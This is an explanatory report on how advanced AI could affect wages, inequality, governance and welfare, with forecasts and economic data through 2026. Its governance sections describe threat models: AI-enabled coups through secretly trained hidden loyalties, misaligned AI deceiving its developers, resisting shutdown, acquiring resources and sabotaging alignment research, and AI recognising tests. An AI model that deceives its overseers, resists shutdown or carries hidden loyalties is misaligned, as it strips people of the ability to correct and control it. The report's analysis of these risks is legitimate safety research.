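The scarcity of hardware also affects which policies would work. As AI services became cheap, revenue from a tax on the use of AI models would shrink relative to the economy, while revenue from a tax on computers and robots would not. Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a non-sellable share of the capital stock, with payments that grow automatically with the economy. A universal basic income funded by capital taxes could distribute just as much, but capital owners would have a reason each year to lobby for smaller increases.

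Governments might not need to redistribute efficiently for most people to gain. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) considers households that consume 70 percent of output until a sudden advance in AI raises output tenfold and cuts their share to 3.5 percent. Without transfers, their consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption leaves households with about three and a half times their original consumption, even if 27 percent of the revenue is wasted. The owners still consume more than 20 times as much as they did before the advance.

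AI agents wrote almost all of Chen's paper from a human specification, but this arithmetic is easy to check and it is correct. The result depends on the size of the boom. If output rises by only half and households' share falls by half, the same tax with the same waste leaves them about 5 percent better off than before. The result also depends on the government being able to collect the tax from people who by then control nearly all the economy.

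Buying shares in AI companies would give households some protection without state help. Chen argues that this can't protect them fully, because founders and early investors hold much of the equity privately and some of the companies that will matter don't exist yet. The people with the most to lose from automation also tend to have the least money to invest.

### Gaps between countries

A government can tax AI owners only if they fall within its jurisdiction, and most countries have no leading AI companies. Growiec and colleagues show that if foreigners own the AI systems and robots, inequality within a country may fall, because the people who gain the most live elsewhere. The country as a whole is poorer than it would be if its own citizens owned the systems and robots, but someone who looked only at inequality within countries would see an improvement.

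Poorer countries have usually caught up by offering cheap labour to foreign and domestic manufacturers. If machines do the work, low wages no longer attract factories, and companies might prefer to build where electricity is cheap and the law protects their property. In Forethought's *will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses how poor countries could permanently stop catching up with rich ones.

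Forecasts for less capable AI also point to wider gaps between rich and poor countries. The International Monetary Fund working paper *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti et al., 2025) models how the effects depend on each country's industries, preparedness and access to data and technology. It estimates that AI could add more than twice as much growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries, and that better preparation in poorer countries would be unlikely to close the gap completely. UNDP's report *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) warns that AI could reverse poorer countries' long period of catching up. The gap may already be widening for other reasons. UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report found that the difference between countries with very high and low human development had grown for four years in a row.

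Late access could be harmful even if every country eventually received the same technology. If the leading countries grow at 2 percent a year, a country ten years behind them is 18 percent poorer. At 15 percent, the GDP growth rate in the extreme scenario for 2030, it is 75 percent poorer. People in the late country might still be getting richer faster than ever, so a wider gap doesn't by itself mean their welfare has fallen. But a delay in medicine does permanent harm, because people who die before a cure reaches them never benefit.

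AI could also narrow some gaps. A village with no doctor has more to gain from good medical advice on a phone than a city with several hospitals does, and software costs little to copy. The village would still need electricity, an internet connection, a system that works well in the local language, and a way to get the medicine.

### Could cheaper goods make up for lower wages?

Wages in the models above are already adjusted for prices. When cognitive wages fall 11.5 percent below the no-AI path, they buy 11.5 percent less of the economy's average output, including everything AI has made cheaper. Optimists often argue that falling wages would matter less if AI made everything cheap, but adding that benefit to these figures would count it twice.

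But averages can mislead here, as they did for British workers who ate bread and made cloth. After a 20 percent pay cut, people can still afford what they used to buy if goods that made up 20 percent of their spending become free. If pay falls by half, goods that made up half their spending have to become free. AI could soon make legal advice, tutoring, entertainment and software very cheap, but most households spend little on these. Americans spend about a third of their budgets on housing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and in big cities much of the price of housing is the price of land. Robots could build houses more cheaply, but they couldn't make more land in central London, and rich owners of AI companies might bid up land prices there.

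Free services are a stronger reason for optimism, because price-adjusted wages, like GDP, mostly leave them out. Korinek and colleagues do not count the value of AI that people use at home. Someone who could never afford a lawyer, a private tutor or a second medical opinion might gain more from free versions than they would lose from a modest pay cut. These gains would also be more equal than gains in income, since a billionaire and a cleaner could use the same system.

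The services might not stay free. Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI companies may be keeping prices low for now to grow quickly, and a few dominant companies could raise them later. Even if the services stay free, a laid-off accountant with an excellent AI doctor and tutor still has to pay the rent. People who lose most of their wages would depend mainly on what they own and what the state gives them.

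## How could governance failures make welfare fall?

If people rely on property and the state instead of wages, their welfare could fall in four ways. Governments could lose their reasons to invest in citizens. People could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. A small group could use AI to seize power, or AI systems could escape human control. Output might keep growing in all four cases, at least for a while.

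### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments look after ordinary people because people bring in revenue and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that wants more tax builds schools and roads, because educated people who can get to work earn more.

AI could remove governments' financial reason to invest in their citizens. If companies replace their workers with AI, income tax revenue would shrink and governments would come to depend on taxes from AI companies. Educating a child would no longer pay for itself through later taxes, so governments would spend less on people, who would have little money left for political campaigns or court cases. A country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might also fall behind countries that didn't.

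The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil doesn't need a productive population either.

But welfare differs widely among oil states. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, under autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to how much rulers feared revolt. Oman's sultan faced a credible threat of revolt and built a welfare state. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have the same effect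 on a government with advanced AI, which could detect most plots early and use drones against an uprising.

Norway is an encouraging exception. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in early 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. However, Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. Established democracies would enter the AI transition in a position more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's.

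Economists and political scientists also dispute whether the resource curse exists. Bad government could cause dependence on oil by keeping other industries from developing. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did hold back democracy from around 1980, after governments had taken over profits that used to go to foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger depends on how directly the state controls the revenue.

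The treatment of pensioners is further evidence against a purely economic account. Rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners and collect little tax on work from them, but governments protect them because they vote. Working voters are also more willing to pay for pensions because they expect to become pensioners themselves. Owners of AI companies would lack a similar reason to support the poor, because they would not expect to become poor.

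AI differs from oil in ways that make the problem worse. Oil states still need people to run ministries and guard palaces, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. AI doesn't run out, and it could eventually do the work of the officials and guards.

The comparison therefore suggests that AI revenue would make it easier for governments to neglect people, but that strong democracies could resist. Where they failed to, most people's welfare would plateau or slowly decline while output grew. Voters could reverse this as long as they could still replace the government, which is why Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

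### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from governments to the whole of society. It points out that people control large systems partly through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly because those systems can't function without them. A company that treats its staff badly enough loses them, and an army can't fight if its soldiers go home. If AI replaces people, they lose the control that comes from being needed, and their deliberate choices have less influence.

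Companies hand tasks, and then decisions, to AI because competitors that do so are cheaper and faster. People earn a smaller share of income, so their spending has less effect on what companies produce. AI systems also write more of what people read and become people's companions. Cultures used to depend on people for their survival, so a movement that persuaded all its followers to stop eating would soon die out. Ideas that harm people could last longer if machines produced and spread them. AI also takes over state administration and policing, and governments need fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

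The three changes can reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying, and AI-written media can make further automation seem natural or inevitable. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Even if each company or ministry responds sensibly to what its rivals are doing, the combined result can be one that almost nobody wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people have less influence than AI systems but may live better than ever, with good medicine and plenty of free time. In the absolute case, they can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because other users of land and energy outbid them. Welfare could therefore rise for decades before it fell, and by then people might be unable to change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only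 if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it, which excludes a society that delegates most decisions but can still take them back.

### Output that does not serve people

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. People consume 80, and the other 20 go into new buildings and machines. Twenty years later it produces 300 units, of which people consume 60 and companies put 240 into chips, robots and power stations. GDP has tripled, but people consume a quarter less. They could still benefit if the machines later produced goods for people, but the loss would last if the machines mostly produced more machines or served the goals of a few owners.

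Output can also fail to serve the people who pay for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time. Companies then have a reason to use AI whose work nobody has properly checked, since they keep the savings and other people bear much of the risk.

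A city might pay an AI contractor $10 million to inspect its bridges and judge the work by the number of reports filed. The contractor could file thousands of convincing reports but miss a serious crack. National accounts mostly value public services at what they cost, so the $10 million would count towards GDP whether or not the bridges were safe. Catalini and colleagues call output that scores well on a measure but doesn't do what people wanted "counterfeit utility". They call an economy full of it, with high nominal output and little human control, a "Hollow Economy".

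They expect checking to get harder for two reasons. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer future experts. Senior experts also help train their AI replacements whenever they turn their knowledge into data. Companies could use AI to check AI, but similar systems may make the same mistakes and miss them for the same reason.

This problem is likely to be much worse for some products than for others. If an AI system writes software that crashes, customers notice and stop buying it. A bridge inspection or a financial audit is harder for them to judge, because a failure may take years to appear. Better tools could make checking cheaper, though, and Catalini and colleagues think enough investment in them would lead to an economy where AI greatly increases what people can do.

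### Would people let it happen?

In his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose power but questions whether everyone would. If human wages disappear, the income from capital still goes to its human owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between them might push those wages very low, and governments could tax the rest. People with money could pay for culture they liked, and would probably avoid media that visibly ruined its users' lives.

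Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose control, because they are few enough to make agreements with one another and could ask honest AI advisers where events were heading. He guesses that a future where AI reliably does what its developers intend but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its developers intend. He also thinks that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good for people, and that people would have time to respond to a problem that developed slowly.

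Ownership and office don't guarantee control, though. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in how governments spend the money. Property also matters more when people can't work, because someone with no wage who loses their savings has nothing to fall back on. Davidson's objection is therefore more convincing about the few people at the top than about a family that owns some shares.

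British kings did not lose their power peacefully, however. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and his son James II fled the country. Conflict of this kind is central to a broader critique in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026). Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could stop it, as if people would watch their society decline without organising against it.

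Jedlička describes several social processes that could change the path. People who lose jobs or autonomy may form anti-AI movements, while those whose livelihoods depend on AI may defend it. The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, so countries will adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform global decline less likely. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, and others will resent systems that restrict their choices. People's expectations of advanced AI may also cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". This could slow AI, speed it up or redirect it.

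People have resisted in the past, but resistance can fail. When the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won rules on the use of AI, but at that time studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted security forces could contain a revolt. Whether resistance works may depend on whether employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers when it happens.

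Jedlička acknowledges that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. Although the critique does not refute the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it makes a smooth, worldwide decline less plausible than an uneven path in which some countries recover and others go through violent conflict. That conflict could lower welfare even if people eventually regained control.

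### Seizure of power

Every past dictator has needed help from many people. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

Advanced AI could help one person or a small group seize power in three ways. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the head of state. A developer could secretly train AI systems to serve one person, and the hidden loyalty could spread as armies and ministries adopted them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into military computers. An elected leader could also use such systems to weaken courts and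 elections gradually, without a military coup.

Military technology has changed the distribution of power before. Drago and Laine cite research on how scarce bronze weapons let small warrior elites in chariots dominate the battlefield. Iron was more plentiful, so rulers could arm much larger forces, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Automated weapons could reverse that change if a ruler needed factories and computers instead of a large army.

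Political freedom would fall abruptly after a coup, but income might not. If output per person were 20 times today's level, a ruler could give everyone today's average income with 5 percent of total output, and even a slightly generous ruler might do so. But Equatorial Guinea's rulers did not provide better health care, although large oil revenues meant they could afford it. People's welfare would depend on what the ruler wanted, and people could do little if that changed.

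Past dictatorships have often weakened when the dictator died or the security forces changed sides. AI could make a regime much more durable, locking in low or very unequal welfare. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AI systems could preserve a ruler's goals exactly and enforce them for as long as the necessary machines survived. An outside power might still overthrow the regime, unless the regime controlled the whole world.

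Moral mistakes could become locked in without a coup if people came to rely on AI systems for their moral and political opinions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that AI trained in the 1960s would have learned moral views that many people at the time saw no problem with. Influential AI systems could likewise preserve present-day mistakes. A country could avoid this by regularly replacing its AI systems and debating their values. A global dictatorship with no rivals and no internal opposition would be much harder to undo.

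Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing access to powerful AI among many people, auditing models for hidden loyalties and making military AI obey the law. These measures would probably work best before anyone had a decisive lead, because a developer with such a lead would need little help from the people the rules are meant to protect.

### Loss of control

In the remaining case, AI systems themselves take power. Many AI researchers call a system misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and can't yet reliably tell what goals a system has acquired. A system rewarded for satisfying customers might learn to help them or to produce whatever gets a good rating.

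A sufficiently capable system with the wrong long-term goal would have reasons to avoid shutdown and acquire money and computing power, because these help with almost any goal. It would also have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. *Gradual disempowerment*, published by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how such systems might deceive their creators and disempower people or drive them to extinction. They might do this because they want the land and energy that people need, even if they don't hate people.

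Critics argue that training might produce systems that pursue only the task they are given, or that developers might find and correct the wrong goals. Weaker systems would probably fail first, in ways that people could see and learn from, and AI systems with different goals might expose each other. The danger is greatest if capabilities advance faster than these safeguards, or if companies follow their rivals in using systems they know are unreliable.

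Loss of control over AI could suddenly cause human extinction while incomes were rising quickly, so people could not predict it from GDP. It could also leave people alive but with a shrinking share of resources, causing a permanent decline in welfare. Companies can reverse a small failure by shutting down the system responsible, but extinction would be irreversible, and recovery from a wider takeover would be difficult if AI controlled communications and weapons.

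This outcome overlaps with gradual disempowerment, since a society that already depends on AI is easier to take over. Davidson thinks the gradual scenario is most distinct when AI is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. He doubts that this situation would last, because millions of AIs working as researchers might solve the remaining alignment problems, or might be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

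### Why institutions might hold

Governments have adapted to major economic changes before. In the nineteenth century, Britain's Parliament limited factory hours and extended the vote to many working men, and most rich countries later built welfare states. These reforms came slowly, while employers needed workers and politicians feared unrest. They suggest that institutions can improve under pressure, but they are weaker evidence that institutions would improve without it.

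AI could also make reform easier to afford. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a cycle in which AI raises output, governments collect more revenue without raising tax rates, and better public services make the economy even more productive. This cycle would counter the intelligence curse only if spending on people still brings a return, or if voters insist on it anyway.

For now, voters still have power. In a discussion of AI-run companies, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct payments to people who lose their jobs. American lawmakers are already discussing taxes on AI, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which adds that part of the revenue could pay for oversight. The case for acting early is strong because most people still earn wages and can strike. *Position: Token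 Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore urges governments to introduce such taxes before they lose the incentive.

AI could also improve government directly. A voter could ask AI to explain a 1,000-page bill clearly, and a small charity could investigate a ministry's spending as thoroughly as a large newspaper does. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that much depends on which changes come first. If AI helps people find information and make joint decisions before it transforms the economy, they will be better prepared for later dangers. If economic upheaval comes first, societies might be richer and more experienced with AI, or they might have mass unemployment and small elites making decisions in secret.

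These arguments are strongest against the intelligence curse, which develops in public and gives voters time to react. They are weaker against a coup or an AI takeover, where a single failure could remove the institutions meant to correct it.

### What would show each mechanism at work?

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence curse | Government revenue rises while spending per person on schools, health and benefits falls | Governments that depend on AI revenue keep raising that spending |
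| Gradual disempowerment | Household consumption falls while output grows, and elections stop changing policy | People dislike an AI-run service and succeed in taking it back |
| Seizure of power | Military or police AI obeys one leader regardless of the law, or auditors find hidden loyalties | Courts and legislatures can inspect these systems and stop their use |
| Loss of control | AI systems deceive monitors or resist shutdown in real use | More capable systems remain honest and easy to stop, even when they could escape |

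Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. But Norway would fail this test even though it looks after its people very well. The revenue share shows how much incentive a government has to neglect its people, so its spending on them is a better sign of whether it is doing so.

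Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring gradual disempowerment by, for example, how many major company decisions AI makes and how much popular media it produces. High numbers alone would not prove harm, since people might be delegating work they were glad to give up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests a more specific danger, that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. Researchers could test this by comparing what people produce with AI to what they produce and endorse without it.

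Hidden loyalties and loss of control are harder to detect because the people or systems responsible have reasons to conceal them. A failed test is strong evidence of a problem, but passing becomes less reassuring as AI gets better at recognising tests.

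## What do forecasters expect, and what do the data show so far?

Economists mostly expect the US economy to keep growing at close to its usual rate until 2050, although they also expect AI to become much more capable by 2030. The data to late 2026 fit that forecast, but they would also fit the early years of much better or much worse paths.

### The main survey

The most detailed forecasts come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports the answers of 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average to complete. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often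 European than those invited, so the results give extra weight to the underrepresented groups.

Respondents estimated which of three descriptions a panel of experts would choose as the best match for AI at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but breakthroughs still come from human-run labs | Fast advances in fields such as solar cells, though no revolutions | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
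| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Do housework and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
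| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not firms use it. A capability counts only if AI is as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. Every group considered the rapid scenario the least likely. On average, superforecasters gave it a 12.6 percent chance and the public gave it 18.1 percent.

The next table gives each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth, first based on its own expectations about AI and then assuming the rapid scenario. The "AI experts" group combines the company employees and the policy researchers.

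| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Readers may see two figures for growth under rapid AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives 3.5 percent, the economists' weighted median for 2045–49. Karger and colleagues write in their abstract that "experts" expect around 4 percent by 2050, without naming a group. The 4 percent figure matches the superforecasters' median for 2045–49 and the economists' unweighted median. It is probably a rounded summary of all the expert groups.

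If AI advances rapidly, economists expect labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to about 59 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 75 percent of US wealth in 2030 and 80 percent in 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023. Their share was last that high in 1939.

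In these forecasts, each measure of welfare follows a different path. Rapid AI progress makes GDP 25 percent larger in 2050 than economists expect overall, but raises the median household's income by only 7 percent, to $100,000. Life satisfaction on the 0–10 ladder is 6.5 instead of 6.7.

The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Under rapid AI, the median economist's 80 percent range for annual growth in 2045–49 runs from 1 to 7 percent.

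### Why the forecasts stay near trend

Economists most often gave slow adoption as the reason. Firms took decades to reorganise around electricity, cars and personal computers. Economists also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of power, chips and data centres.

Slow adoption is a good explanation of the forecast for 2025–29, because even in the rapid scenario AI might not reach its full abilities until the end of 2030. It explains the forecast for 2045–49 less well, because by then firms would have had about 15 years to adopt AI that can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Factories were slow to benefit from electricity partly because people had to redesign them, but AI that capable could do much of that redesign itself. Laws and weak links could still hold growth down, but growth reaches almost 10 percent by 2040 in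 Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, which includes weak links. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

Published growth models differ mostly in what they assume AI can do, but the economists in this survey disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues attribute about 84 percent of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 to each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent to disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent to disagreement about which scenario will happen.

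The last figure is small partly because economists expect only 1.3 percentage points more growth in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. An economist who raised the probability of rapid AI from 7 to 20 percent would add less than 0.2 points to the growth forecast. Some of the 16 percent may still reflect disagreement about AI, since two people could imagine quite different abilities within the same scenario.

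### Has AI already overtaken the scenarios?

AI has passed parts of the slow scenario four years early. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced a repeated survey in which the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In 2026, OpenAI's systems solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, cite that result in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* as a sign that AI is speeding up research.

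Shorter-term forecasts have also looked too cautious. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

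As of late 2026, the rapid scenario has not arrived, mainly because robots are far from being able to fix the plumbing in any home in the world. AI is beyond the slow scenario in mathematics but much closer to it in housework.

This progress would change the economists' growth forecasts only slightly. Their forecasts for the three scenarios average 2.5 percent growth for 2025–29 when weighted by the probabilities they gave. Ruling out the slow scenario and keeping the other two in proportion raises the average to 2.8 percent. Karger and colleagues also found in February 2026 that members of the expert panel considered rapid AI progress more likely than the original respondents had but made much the same economic forecasts. These forecasts would be badly wrong only if economists have misjudged how very capable AI affects an economy.

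### Forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel's latest estimates date from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
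| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100. The same experts give roughly a 25 percent chance that two more of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

Groups differ more on smaller disasters. The median expert gives a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters give 70 percent and the public 35 percent.

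The clearest comparison between groups on extinction comes from an older tournament, which the institute held from June to October 2022 and described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1 percent and of AI-caused extinction at 0.38 percent. AI experts gave 12 and 3 percent. Both groups considered extinction about a fifth to a quarter as likely as a catastrophe, so the newer 10 percent figure should not be read as a probability of extinction.

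Estimates of extinction risk deserve much less trust than the growth forecasts. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* describes a 2023 survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that experts' and superforecasters' 2022 estimates of AI extinction risk also varied widely, from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th.

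### Data centres are not yet productivity

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government estimate that Axios reported in November. That is well above trend, but growth also passed 4 percent in the third quarter of 2023, when few firms used AI.

The most visible effect of AI on the economy so far is spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), an economist who advised President Obama, estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP.

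Yet Furman estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because he assumes that imports make up three-quarters of the extra spending. If a US company buys $100 of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the same $100 as an import because nobody in the United States produced it. The boom in share prices has added about as much to GDP, since people spend more when their shares are worth more. Together the two have raised GDP by 0.6 percent and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

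Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which he warns in *What If?* tends to show small responses. Even if the true effect were twice as large, it would still be a rise in demand, which could reverse if the boom ended. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it, but it raises productivity only if AI helps people produce more per hour. Furman's estimate leaves out any such productivity gains, which he calls "debatable and not large".

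Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the spending will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of US GDP a year. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that demand from AI has raised the price of components such as memory chips, which is already making consumer electronics more expensive for households.

Output per hour is a better test of whether AI makes work more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) puts average growth at 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6 percent since then. The latest figure is therefore above the recent average but slightly below the older one.

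It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to AI. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms had started to benefit from earlier investment, as the J-curve predicts. Carollo and colleagues find that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread. Their explanation fits the timing better. The latest figure is also at the low end of the past two years' range, which one would not expect early in a liftoff.

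### Jobs and pay

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns young workers. Karger and colleagues summarise a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no larger in firms that had adopted AI, so something else may explain at least part of the decline.

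Older workers and the overall mix of occupations show little change. Employment in industries highly exposed to AI has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages in those industries have not fallen. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes Peter McCrory, who concluded in July that AI had no significant effect on the US labour market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. That warning could still prove right, since the deadline is years away.

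Weak hiring alone is not good evidence of automation. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) noted that job creation and labour force growth were both near zero in 2025. When few new workers arrive, an economy can add few jobs without unemployment rising much. We can also learn little about pay from forecasts of total employment. For example, the projection in Euronews' *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026) doesn't show whether workers would earn more.

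Labour's share of income has fallen further. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times reports that 2026 could be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out self-employed people's earnings, so it is lower than the 60 percent in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. Those scenarios predict a falling share, but the share has been drifting down since the 1970s, long before AI could have been the cause.

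### Are people better off?

There is much less direct evidence on welfare. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) used surveys of German workers from 2000 to 2020 and found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health in occupations exposed to AI. Physical health seemed to improve slightly, especially among workers without a degree. The paper did find slightly lower life and job satisfaction when it measured exposure by workers' own reports. The data end two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they provide little evidence about people who now work with language models or fear losing their jobs to them.

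The benefits of free AI services are easier to measure. Economists ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a month. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson report an average of $98 among American users of generative AI. Across all these users, that comes to $97 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of GDP, though GDP includes almost none of it.

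Newer estimates are higher but less direct. In June and July 2026, experts on the forecasting panel predicted that American chatbot users would say they wanted about $450 to give up AI for a month, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A minority of heavy users would pull up the average, so a typical person probably gains much less.

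The same experts expect AI to do far more for health than for happiness. They forecast a US life expectancy in 2100 of 95 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, up from 79 in 2023. But in most scenarios, they expect the world's average life satisfaction to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. Some mentioned unequal gains and a loss of purpose.

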